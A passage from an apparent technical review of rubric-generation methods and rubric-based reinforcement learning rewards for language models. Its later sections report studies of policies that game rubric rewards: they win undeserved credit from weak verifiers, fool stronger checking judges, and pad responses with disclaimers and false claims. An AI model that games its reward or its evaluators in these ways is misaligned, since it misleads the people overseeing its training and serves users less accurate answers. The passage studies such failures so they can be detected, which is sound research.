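In RubricBench, Zhang and colleagues measured criterion matching as well as preference accuracy. Let $M$ be the number of human criteria for a prompt and $H$ the number that at least one generated criterion matches. Let $K$ be the number of generated criteria and $U$ the number that match no human criterion. Then

$$\text{recall}=\frac{H}{M},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{U}{K},\qquad \text{structural F1}=\frac{2\times\text{recall}\times\text{precision}}{\text{recall}+\text{precision}},$$

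where precision is 1 minus the hallucination rate. Structural F1 is high only if both recall and precision are high.

Suppose an expert writes five criteria and a model writes eight. The model's criteria match three of the expert's, so recall is 3/5 = 0.60. Four of the model's criteria match nothing, so the hallucination rate and precision are both 0.50, and structural F1 is about 0.55. The model's four matching criteria correspond to only three of the expert's, so at least two of them cover the same point.

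Zhang and colleagues compared five methods that prompt a model to write rubrics:

| Method | Structural F1 | Recall | Hallucination rate | Average number of criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RocketEval | 38.3 | 35.4% | 54.1% | 4.4 |
| CheckEval | 38.2 | 53.8% | 68.7% | 14.6 |
| OpenRubrics prompt | 31.5 | 47.5% | 72.6% | 15.4 |
| Auto-Rubric | 28.3 | 40.4% | 76.2% | 13.2 |
| TICK | 24.8 | 26.3% | 74.1% | 6.3 |

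CheckEval had the highest recall but still missed nearly half of the human criteria. It may lead because it starts from broad criteria that people wrote.

The hallucination rates overstate how often generated criteria are bad. The human rubrics mostly have four to six criteria, because the reviewers kept only essential points that both annotators agreed on. If a generated rubric has 15 criteria and each human criterion matches only one of them, at least nine must count as hallucinations, even if all 15 are sensible. A good criterion that one annotator wrote and the reviewer dropped would also count as a hallucination.

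A separate analysis gives better evidence that many of the extra criteria are poor. Zhang and colleagues rated 574 human and 732 generated criteria for how necessary each was to the request and how rigidly it was worded. They gave the lowest necessity rating to 17.9% of the generated criteria and 10.1% of the human ones. Criteria that were both rigid and unnecessary made up 13.7% of the generated set and 8.4% of the human set. These differences are much smaller than hallucination rates of around 70% suggest.

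In one prompt, a user asks for Java code that converts every possible SQL query into a query for MongoDB, a different kind of database. Covering every case isn't realistic, so the human rubric requires the response to say so and to define which queries the code supports. The generated rubric omits this and unnecessarily requires a particular software library and design pattern that the user never mentioned. Under the generated rubric, a response that claimed to handle every case ranked above one that acknowledged its limits.

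A higher structural F1 doesn't guarantee better judgments. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, preference accuracy was 57.8% with the OpenRubrics prompt and 53.8% with CheckEval, although CheckEval matched the human criteria more closely.

### Matching the answer as well as the topic

A generated criterion can cover the same topic as an expert's but omit the fact that makes the expert's useful. In the bicarbonate example, "recommends a dose for the first four hours" covers the same topic as "recommends about 150 mEq over four hours", but a response that recommends the dangerous 780 mEq would meet the first criterion.

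*FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage of expert financial rubrics in two ways. The stricter version counts two criteria as a match only if they have the same requirement and the same expected value. The looser version ignores the value.

They also built a generator that looks up the values. Experts first write general guidance on evidence, calculations and scoring. Models use this guidance to draft a bank of 200 common tasks with 1,224 reusable criteria, which the experts then screen. For each new question, GPT-5.6 Sol searches the web and runs calculations, and it must support every expected value with a cited source or a script. It is given no responses or reference answers, and it may use only sources published by a fixed cutoff date. Claude Opus 5 then reopens the sources and recalculates the values. Finally, a program rejects rubrics that break the experts'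 rules, such as that more than half of the points must go to what the question asks for.

Lee and colleagues tested six rubric generators on 125 questions from three benchmarks. They used each rubric to score responses from the same eight models, with three other models acting as verifiers and deciding by majority vote. The table compares FinAutoRubric with Qworld, which expands a question into scenarios and perspectives and writes criteria for each. Ranking agreement is Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 when two rubrics order the responses identically and about 0 when their orders are unrelated.

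| Benchmark | Generator | Coverage, values must match | Coverage, values ignored | Ranking agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFinanceBench | FinAutoRubric | 60.8% | 77.7% | 0.616 |
| BigFinanceBench | Qworld | 24.1% | 91.8% | 0.423 |
| FrontierFinance | FinAutoRubric | 40.7% | 44.6% | 0.510 |
| FrontierFinance | Qworld | 17.1% | 68.1% | 0.345 |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | FinAutoRubric | 80.8% | 93.5% | 0.678 |
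| Finance Agent Benchmark | Qworld | 16.9% | 93.9% | 0.542 |

When values are ignored, Qworld covers more expert criteria than FinAutoRubric on all three benchmarks, though only barely on the last. But Qworld has the lowest ranking agreement of all six generators on every benchmark. A developer who chose a generator by this looser measure of coverage would therefore pick Qworld over FinAutoRubric and get worse rankings.

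The stricter measure is better but not reliable either. Of the five rival methods, a single direct request to GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest strict coverage on every benchmark but never the highest ranking agreement. On BigFinanceBench, it covered 32.5% of the criteria with their values and had a ranking agreement of 0.488, while TICK covered 20.5% and had an agreement of 0.522.

FinAutoRubric's lead also reflects how much work goes into each rubric. The writer and reviewer can spend nearly two hours on one question, while the rival methods use a single call or a short series of steps. When Lee and colleagues removed the reviews on BigFinanceBench, strict coverage fell from 60.8% to 41.9% and ranking agreement from 0.616 to 0.523. Removing the task bank instead lowered coverage only to 56.0% and agreement to 0.581, so checking the values seems to matter more than the reusable criteria. The team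 did not train a policy on the rubrics.

### Why a longer rubric can be less accurate

Adding a criterion to a rubric can never lower recall, because the new criterion either matches another of the expert's criteria or leaves the number of matches unchanged. But it can lower the rubric's validity, meaning how well its scores reflect quality.

In the model of a judge that Shen and colleagues used for RRD, a rubric can gain recall and still become less accurate. Suppose an expert rubric has six criteria, and a short generated rubric contains five of them. Each criterion has equal weight, an edge of 0.3 in favour of the better response, and independent noise with a variance of 1. Then $X$, the squared total edge divided by the total noise variance, is $(5\times0.3)^2/5=0.45$. If the noise is normal, the rubric picks the better response about 75% of the time. A long rubric contains all six expert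 criteria plus 14 irrelevant ones with the same weight and noise but no edge. Recall rises from 83% to 100%, but $X$ falls to $(6\times0.3)^2/20=0.16$ and accuracy falls to about 66%.

The effect of adding criteria depends on what they check. A criterion that every response meets adds no noise, but it takes up part of the total weight, which narrows the gaps between scores. A criterion that requires a figure without specifying the correct one can do more harm, because a response can earn credit for a wrong number.

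The expert rubrics can also reward long lists. Lee and colleagues note that the FrontierFinance rubrics contain many facts the questions do not ask for. A generator that lists everything loosely related to a question will match more of these facts, whether or not they belong in a good answer.

### The same ranking with less room to improve

Generated rubrics can favour the same models as expert rubrics and still be much easier to satisfy. *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) contains 282 real questions from patients and carers who had contacted a pancreatic cancer charity. Two oncology fellows each wrote a rubric for every question independently. Language models polished and merged the two versions, and a third fellow decided what to keep. The final rubrics have 3,130 criteria, about 11 per question.

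GPT-5 then wrote its own rubrics from the same guidelines and sample responses from four models. Zhao and colleagues scored 22 models with both sets. The generated rubrics raised the average score by 17.9 points, but 18 of the 22 models moved by at most one rank. Grok-4 rose from 80.4% to 95.2%, the highest score under the generated rubrics. It was one of the four models whose responses GPT-5 saw, so GPT-5 may have taken some criteria from Grok-4's answers.

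This inflation does little harm to a leaderboard, because readers mainly want to know which model is better, and the order barely changes. The 22 models also differ greatly in quality, scoring from 46.5% to 82.3% under the fellows' rubrics, and averaging over 282 questions cancels out many of the errors on individual questions.

Scoring responses for a reward is harder than ranking models. GRPO compares responses that the same policy wrote to the same prompt, and these usually differ much less than responses from 22 models. The policy also gets an update from each prompt separately, so an error on one prompt isn't averaged out before it affects training. Stable model rankings are therefore weak evidence that a rubric can rank the responses within a GRPO group.

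Adding exactly 17.9 points to every response would not affect GRPO, because it subtracts the group's average. The problem is that the generated rubrics leave less room for improvement. Grok-4 could gain only 4.8 points under them, compared with 19.6 under the fellows' rubrics. If a policy reached the same level, most of its responses to many prompts would score at or near the maximum, and the reward would do little to correct faults that the fellows' criteria still penalize. Dividing each advantage by the spread of scores in the group, as some versions of GRPO do, would give the remaining differences more weight but would also magnify the verifier's mistakes.

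### Searching for gaps with sample responses

A developer writing rubrics for new prompts has no expert rubric to compare them with. Rubricon, the pipeline that Tkachenko and colleagues released in October 2026, looks for gaps by testing draft rubrics on responses. (It is unrelated to Rubicon, an earlier model trained with rubric rewards.)

Rubricon starts with five responses from a strong model, GPT-5.1, and three from a weak one, Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.1 writes five draft rubrics, and GPT-5 mini checks every criterion against all eight responses three times. The strong–weak edge of a criterion is the strong model's pass rate minus the weak model's. If strong responses pass a criterion 80% of the time and weak ones 20%, its edge is 0.60. An edge near zero suggests a shallow criterion, and a negative edge may mean that it rewards the wrong thing. Rubricon keeps the draft with the highest average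 edge, then looks for missing criteria in four steps:

1. It takes useful criteria from the other four drafts, skipping those that every sample response passes.
2. It splits the prompt into separate requirements and adds a criterion for any that the rubric does not fully cover.
3. GPT-5.1 writes deliberately bad responses that the rubric might miss. A reviewer that cannot see the rubric lists their faults, and Rubricon turns any unchecked fault into a criterion.
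4. GPT-5.1 writes a response meant to satisfy every criterion. A reviewer again works without the rubric and lists what a good answer would still need.

Rubricon then deletes criteria with an edge below −0.10, along with any that a language model flags as satisfiable by a weak or evasive response. It runs the additions and deletions twice.

The main test scored responses from eight other models, some newer than GPT-5.1, with both the generated and the expert rubrics. The table gives the average rank correlation between the two sets of scores. RRD, here with whitened weights, was the strongest competing method on average.

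| Benchmark | Expert criteria | Rubricon criteria | RRD criteria | Rubricon correlation | RRD correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProfBench (finance, consulting, physics) | 30.5 | 41.9 | 26.0 | 0.424 | 0.394 |
| ACE (everyday consumer tasks) | 7.4 | 25.0 | 26.7 | 0.385 | 0.316 |
| PRBench (finance, law) | 16.6 | 38.8 | 25.4 | 0.516 | 0.497 |
| HealthBench | 14.7 | 23.4 | 23.4 | 0.388 | 0.365 |
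| Average | 17.3 | 32.3 | 25.4 | 0.428 | 0.393 |

Rubricon's longer rubrics may explain its lead on ProfBench and PRBench, but not on ACE or HealthBench, where the two methods produce about the same number of criteria. ProfBench has only 28 tasks here, too few to tell which method is better.

Adding more criteria was not enough to match Rubricon. When Tkachenko and colleagues merged all five drafts without removing anything, the merged rubrics averaged 103 criteria and a correlation of 0.402. This beat the best single draft, at 0.364, but not Rubricon, which used less than a third as many criteria.

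In the first round, borrowing from other drafts and checking the prompt's explicit requirements left the correlation at 0.362, slightly below the selected draft's. Testing with bad responses raised it to 0.388, looking for omissions in a response that met every criterion raised it to 0.395, and deleting poor criteria raised it to 0.408. Most of what the draft lacked was therefore probably missing from the prompt too, and a model found it more easily by criticising a response than by rereading the prompt.

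One case from HealthBench shows the limits of the test. A user asks whether to give over-the-counter medicine to a friend whose throat is swelling after eating peanuts. The draft rubric already covers calling an ambulance and using an adrenaline injector. Rubricon adds, among other criteria, that the friend still needs urgent medical evaluation if the symptoms improve, which is sound advice because severe allergic reactions can return. Yet after the additions and before any deletions, the correlation with the physicians' scores on this prompt fell from 0.613 to 0.420. A correlation over eight responses is noisy, but a useful addition can easily lower agreement with an expert rubric that does not check the same point.

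An average correlation of 0.428 is also far from perfect agreement. Tkachenko and colleagues did not measure how well two experts' rubrics for the same prompt would agree, so nobody knows how much higher the correlation could realistically be.

### Choosing criteria with item response theory

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, approach rubric size from the other direction. They start with a large pool of criteria and ask how few can give nearly the same ranking as the pool. Their method uses item response theory, which test designers developed to choose exam questions. The chance that system $i$ meets criterion $j$ is

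$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the system's ability, $b_j$ is the criterion's difficulty, and $a_j$ is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates systems just above and below that difficulty. The information that the criterion gives about a system with ability $\theta$ is $I_j(\theta)=a_j^2P_j(\theta)(1-P_j(\theta))$.

A criterion gives the most information about a system that has an even chance of passing it. A criterion with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0 gives 0.25 units of information about a system with ability 0. A system with ability 3 passes it 95% of the time, so the information falls to 0.045. Easy criteria may therefore separate weak systems well but reveal little about strong ones.

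The method first removes criteria on which the judges often disagree. If all judges agree on $n$ of the $t$ responses they checked, the criterion scores $(n+1)/(t+2)$, and it stays only if this score reaches a threshold. The method then repeatedly selects the criterion that adds the most information about ability levels that the already selected criteria measure poorly.

On decision-support tasks from a financial research benchmark, the method needed 49 criteria to reach a rank correlation of 0.95 with a reference ranking of 15 systems, while random selection needed 131. On tasks about weighing evidence, the method needed 28 and random selection needed 51. The reference ranking came from the half of the pool that the method had not used, so the method was not just recovering its own selection.

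The evidence for the detailed statistical model is weaker. In five of the six datasets, standard tests favoured a simpler version in which every criterion has the same discrimination. The gains therefore come mainly from choosing criteria of suitable difficulty and spreading them across ability levels. Removing disputed criteria raised agreement with human labels on JudgmentBench, measured by kappa, from 0.604 to 0.743. This is expected because criteria that judges apply consistently are easier to grade, but being easier to grade doesn't make them more important. The language-model judges were also more lenient than people, passing 56% to 63% of cases on JudgmentBench, while people passed 47%.

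*CalibratedRubric* measures what a developer can leave out of a known list of criteria, but as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the method "cannot recover dimensions absent from the candidate pool". If no criterion in the pool covers the umbilical cord, the reference ranking does not account for it either, and even a perfect correlation would not reveal the omission.

The method also gives no value to a criterion that every tested system passes. This saves money on a benchmark but is risky for a reward. If all current responses tell a patient to see a doctor, the method would drop the criterion for that advice, and a policy could later stop giving it without losing points.

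### Errors and gaps in expert rubrics

All these comparisons treat the expert rubric as correct, but Lee and colleagues found errors in 3 of the 45 expert rubrics they examined closely. One rubric stated that revenue had fallen in two of Intel's divisions in 2024, when it had grown in both. Strict coverage requires a generated rubric's expected values to match the expert's, so a generated rubric with the right figures would lose credit.

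Three in-house analysts also compared the expert and generated rubrics for those 45 questions without being told which was which. In 135 judgments, they chose the FinAutoRubric version 107 times and the expert version 21 times, with 7 ties. However, the analysts worked for the team that built the generator, and they could have guessed which rubrics were generated because only those used fractions of a point. Their reasons are still useful because they show that two analysts disagreed about whether a rubric should give points for intermediate calculations.

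Other expert collections have similar problems. Tkachenko and colleagues excluded ProfBench's chemistry tasks because the expert criteria were vague and inconsistent about numerical precision. They also found that HealthBench's human-written responses do not score highly on its physicians' rubrics. Either those responses leave out important things or the rubrics require more than a good answer needs. In both cases, a high score measures how well a response meets a particular list of criteria.

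In *PanCanBench*, two fellows disagreed even when applying the criteria to the same responses, with a kappa of only 0.518. More importantly, a high score did not mean a response was accurate. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score, 82.3%, but made factual errors more often than the other GPT-family models in the study. Claude models had the lowest scores among proprietary models, mainly because their answers were shorter. The fellows' rubrics measure completeness well but can't list every false statement a response might contain.

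Zhao and colleagues therefore checked facts separately. They split each response into individual claims and counted a claim as false only if GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each with web search, both judged it wrong. By this measure, the share of responses containing an error ranged from 6.0% to 53.8% across models. For example, Llama 3.1 8B described a chemotherapy drug as a targeted therapy, a mistake that the rubric had not anticipated. A check like this can find false statements that a rubric doesn't cover, but it can't identify missing advice.

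Two independent expert drafts could give a rough estimate of how many criteria a rubric leaves out. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. If two experts each write ten criteria for a prompt and six are the same, the same calculation gives about 10 × 10 / 6 = 17 relevant criteria. The two drafts contain 14 different criteria, so about three are probably in neither. The true number would usually be higher, because experts tend to think of the same obvious points and miss the same obscure ones. The *PanCanBench* fellows also saw the same sample responses, which would increase the overlap. Still, RubricBench and *PanCanBench* both started from two independent drafts per prompt, so publishing those drafts would let other researchers make this estimate with little extra work.

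## How a trained model games a rubric

A policy games a rubric when it raises its reward without writing better responses. It can do this in two ways. In a verifier failure, the verifier credits a criterion that the response does not meet. For a prompt about a woman in labour, a response might earn the points for first aid involving the umbilical cord just by mentioning the cord. In a rubric-design failure, the verifier applies every criterion correctly, but the rubric doesn't check something that matters. For the same prompt, the response might add a harmful instruction that no criterion covers.

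Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured both kinds of failure in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026.

### Two verifiers and a panel

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was trained with GRPO on RubricHub's rubrics. Two runs used 12,519 medical prompts and two used 19,806 science prompts. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the policy's responses to test prompts. The panel and the training verifier graded the same responses against the same criteria, so any gap between their scores came from how each applied the criteria.

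Before training, the team compared both verifiers' verdicts with the panel's majority verdict on responses from the untrained policy. The last two columns are shares of all verdicts.

| Verifier | Field | Agrees with panel | Wrongly credits | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
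| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

The panel can be wrong too. Checked against about 3,200 verdicts by human experts in each field, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives passes and fails equal weight. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, which confirms that it is the weaker verifier. But GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel members, so these results give little reason to side with the panel when the two disagree.

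### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to know how much of what the policy had just learned was gaming. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training verifier credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that the whole panel rejects:

$$E=\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $N_k$ is 1 if criterion $k$ is newly credited and 0 otherwise, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel models reject it. The sums cover every criterion for every test prompt. The table shows an invented case with five of the physicians' criteria for the labour prompt.

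| Criterion | Weight | Credited before | Credited now | Panel models that accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff will arrange urgent transfer | 10 | yes | yes | 3 |
| Names warning signs | 9 | no | yes | 3 |
| Raise the hips, do not push the cord back | 7 | no | yes | 0 |
| Massage, cold packs and salty water for heavy bleeding | 7 | no | yes | 1 |
| Takes the setting into account | 8 | no | no | 0 |

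The three newly credited criteria have a total weight of 23. The panel unanimously rejects only the cord criterion, which has a weight of 7, so the exploitation rate is 7/23, or 30%. If a majority were enough, the bleeding criterion would also count and the rate would be 61%. The team therefore treats its figures as lower bounds.

They measured the rate on 300 test prompts per field, every 25 training steps:

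| Field | GPT-4o-mini as verifier | GPT-OSS-120B as verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

A high rate does not prove gaming. Verdicts on borderline criteria can flip between checkpoints even if the policy has learned nothing, so some new credits will always be wrong. The rate can also rise while the number of wrong credits stays the same. If a policy gains credit on ten equally weighted criteria and four of those credits are wrong, the rate is 40%. If it later stops improving and gains six credits, four of them wrong, the rate is 67%.

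The rewards are clearer evidence that undeserved credit built up. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the training reward kept rising in both medicine and science. The reward based on the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in medicine by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. In science it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and then levelled off. By the panel's standards, the policy kept most of its early improvement, but the training reward increasingly overstated how much it had improved.

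With GPT-OSS-120B, the two rewards stayed close together. Some of the remaining 15% to 28% may be verdicts that GPT-OSS-120B got right and the panel got wrong.

Larger policies had the same problem. The team repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5. Both earned more reward from the panel than the 7B policy, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

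### The decline on outside tests

GPT-4.1 graded the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, using criteria the policies had never trained on. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9 at step 350 and still scored 31.6 at step 450. The paper says the GPT-4o-mini run lost 25% of its gain, but the paper's scores give 19%. Each setting had only one training run, so the size and timing of the decline could easily vary.

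*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026), by a different team from *Rubric Armor*, found a similar pattern with a newer policy, Qwen3-8B. The team also trained on RubricHub with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy on outside benchmarks. On the hard subset of HealthBench, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. On ResearchQA, the score from Claude fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

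A judge that is always too strict or too lenient could not make one score fall while the other rises. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's errors might change as the policy changes, so they looked at the responses, which had filled up with repeated headings and placeholder lists. GPT-4o-mini's mistakes were also almost always too lenient. At step 600, it rejected at most 3.1% of criteria that Claude accepted. In the science run, every late response reached the length limit, so cut-off endings may account for part of the steep fall on ResearchQA.

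These results are not fully independent confirmation, because both teams work mainly at Scale AI and used the same training data and the same weak verifier.

### How verifiers give undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from their four runs. GPT-5.4 summarised the logic of each mistake in one sentence, without naming the topic, and a smaller model sorted the summaries into three types. The examples below are invented and use RubricHub's rubric for the patient with the red foot.

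| Type of mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A compound criterion is only partly met | 36.0% | The response must use the phrase "dependent rubor" and define it. It uses the phrase but gives no definition. |
| Implied content counts as stated | 34.6% | The response must tell the patient to inform the surgeon. It says only that follow-up is important after surgery. |
| The response matches the topic but not the claim | 29.4% | The response must explain that gravity and changes in circulation after surgery cause the redness. It discusses circulation in general. |

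The first type occurred even though the verifier's instructions said to reject a criterion if any required part was missing. Checking one criterion at a time is unlikely to solve the problem either, because it changed agreement with the experts' medical verdicts by less than 1.5 points compared with checking the whole rubric at once.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but frontier models make them too. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives examples from tasks where a model works with files and tools. One criterion required combining similar software tests, but GPT-5.4 accepted a response that combined only some of them. Another required text in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted English because the user had written in English. A third required the model to read a file before editing it. The judge passed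 a response that skipped this step, on the grounds that the model had just created the file and so already had its contents.

GPT-5.4 is also on the panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used. If the whole panel makes the same mistake as the training verifier, the exploitation rate cannot detect it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, describes a severe case of this shared error. Policies trained with judges that reason before answering produced responses that also fooled the stronger judge used to check them. These responses won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard V2.

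### Better scores for worse responses

To look for rubric-design failure, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the responses of the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with those of the untrained model on 500 prompts. The panel judged each pair with and without the rubric. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

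On 432 prompts, judging with the rubric and judging without it both produced a clear winner. The trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it on 304 of these, and the opposite happened on only 8. The same models gave both sets of verdicts, so weak verification can't easily explain the reversal.

The judges without a rubric also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table includes a second test on HealthBench prompts.

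| Quality | RubricHub, untrained | RubricHub, trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

On RubricHub prompts, the trained policy improved only in completeness. Its average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, which explains much of the loss in conciseness and probably some of the loss in factual correctness. The factual correctness score depends on the number of errors (one or two earn a 5, five or more earn a 1), so a response three times as long will usually score lower even if the same share of its claims is wrong.

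The team's analysis of individual claims fits this explanation. Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more of the criteria asking for content contained more incorrect claims, but the share of their claims that were incorrect was no higher. The policy may not have become less accurate per claim, but a patient would still read more false statements.

The reversal may also look larger because the judges were instructed to score a response with many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter response that is fully accurate. This is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it penalises exactly the change that training produced. No humans judged the pairs, and some patients might prefer the fuller answer.

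The reversal was much smaller on HealthBench prompts. Without a rubric, the judges preferred the untrained model on 57% of the prompts where both methods produced a clear winner.

A better verifier reduced the fall in overall rating but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. Even in the science run with GPT-OSS-120B, which did best, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons judged without a rubric.

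### A replication and a counterexample

In October, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) from KAIST and Carnegie Mellon University reproduced the reversal in *Eat Your Precision*. They trained the same policy on the same two parts of RubricHub, minus the ResearchQA prompts, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the verifier. When GPT-5.4 judged the responses without a rubric, it preferred the trained policy to the untrained model on 3.1% of medical test prompts and 38.6% of science ones. Medical responses grew from about 2,400 to 9,200 characters.

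The science result is very close to the earlier 37.6%, while the medical result is much worse than before, perhaps because the responses were so much longer. However, Ryu and colleagues used the judge instructions from the Scale AI study, so their replication doesn't show whether those instructions make the problem look worse than it is.

Training on rubrics does not always make responses look worse to judges that have no rubric. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested policies that answer questions from retrieved documents, comparing those rewarded with rubrics to otherwise identical ones rewarded only for retrieval. Two judges without rubrics gave the rubric-trained policies slightly higher scores, for example 0.755 instead of 0.743. This is weaker evidence than the Scale AI results because the judges were less capable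 and the comparison was with another trained policy, but it suggests that the reversal depends on the task and the rubrics.

### Why adding content pays

The structure of the rubrics is a likely explanation. If every criterion rewards a response for containing something, adding a sentence can earn points but can hardly lose any. A false sentence does not lower the policy's reward unless a criterion covers that error.

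Suppose an extra sentence has a 10% chance of meeting a new 10-point criterion and a 30% chance of being wrong. If the rubric doesn't check for the error, the sentence gains 0.1 × 10 = 1 point on average, so a policy trained on that rubric should learn to add such sentences. Little besides the length limit and the penalty for drift would then stop responses from growing. If the rubric instead deducts 8 points for the error, the sentence loses 0.3 × 8 − 1 = 1.4 points on average, and the policy should learn to leave such sentences out.

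RubricHub has no negative criteria because Li and colleagues found that such criteria lowered benchmark scores. A positive criterion such as "contains no false claims" can still discourage errors. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 RubricHub criteria. Those that require something to be present had 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for correctness or forbid something had 8.6%. On HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

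The next table shows the share of each kind of criterion that responses met before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B, weighted by points.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Lists particular items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
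| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids something forbidden | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The largest gains were in disclaimers and topic mentions, which a policy can add to almost any response without knowing much about the question. Responses also broke explicit prohibitions more often after training.

Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this evidence is correlational. Rubric scores, response length and the number of false claims all rose during the same training runs, so the data can't show that the balance of criteria caused the other changes. They suggest testing the explanation directly, for example by changing the criteria's weights.

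Ryu and colleagues had a language model increase the weights of criteria that check for the absence of something, then trained the policy again. Its win rate against the untrained model rose only from 3.1% to 8.5% on RubricHub's medical prompts, and fell from 7.1% to 6.3% on HealthBench. Adding two general criteria, that every part of the response must be necessary and every claim correct, produced a win rate of 4.3% on the medical prompts. But when they also scored each sentence for necessity and correctness, the trained policy won 68.0% of comparisons.

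The balance of weights is therefore probably not the main cause, although a much larger increase might have had more effect. The results fit the narrower explanation that adding content raises the score when no part of the reward checks each addition. Specific prohibitions cover only the errors that their writer anticipated. A general criterion such as "every claim is correct" penalizes only the first false claim, because the response then has no more points to lose on that criterion.

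### A warning signal from the policy

Checking for gaming with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues developed a warning signal, the self-internalization gap, that requires only the policy and the rubrics. It measures how closely the policy's normal responses resemble those it writes when given the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the policy receives a prompt with its rubric and writes ten responses. The team then calculates how probable the policy finds each response with the rubric in view and without it. Let $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ be the average log-probability per token with the rubric and $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ the average without it. The gap is

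$$\Delta=\text{mean}\left(\ell^{\text{prompt}}-\ell^{\text{cond}}\right),$$

averaged over all responses to 300 test prompts. It is normally negative because the responses were written with the rubric in view. If the two averages are −0.80 and −0.50, the gap is −0.30. If training brings them to −0.60 and −0.45, the gap narrows to −0.15, and the policy has moved closer to writing without the rubric what it would write with it.

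This works as a warning signal because the panel scores the policy's responses much higher when the policy can see the criteria. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the panel gave these responses between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while normal responses never exceeded 0.38. Real improvement should therefore narrow the gap, but learning to exploit the verifier should not, because the features that wrongly earn credit from GPT-4o-mini are not what the policy writes when it tries to meet the criteria.

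In all four runs, the gap correlated strongly with the panel's reward (0.91 to 0.97). Two measures that both improve early in training can easily correlate this strongly, so comparing when each was at its best is a better test. In every run, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, both points came in the middle of training, but the training reward was still rising at or near the end.

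Response length does not seem to explain the result. Responses grew most in the runs with GPT-4o-mini, and in those runs the gap stopped narrowing.

Stopping training at the right time brought only a small benefit. For the 7B, 14B and 32B medical policies, the checkpoint with the narrowest gap scored at most 0.13 points below the best checkpoint on the 100-point panel reward. The checkpoint with the highest training reward scored between 0.45 and 1.81 points below the best.

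The signal also can't detect rubric-design failure. If a rubric encourages long responses with many false claims, a policy that follows it more closely will narrow the gap. This seems to have happened in the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, where the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, but judges without a rubric still preferred the untrained model.

### Planting a bias in the judge

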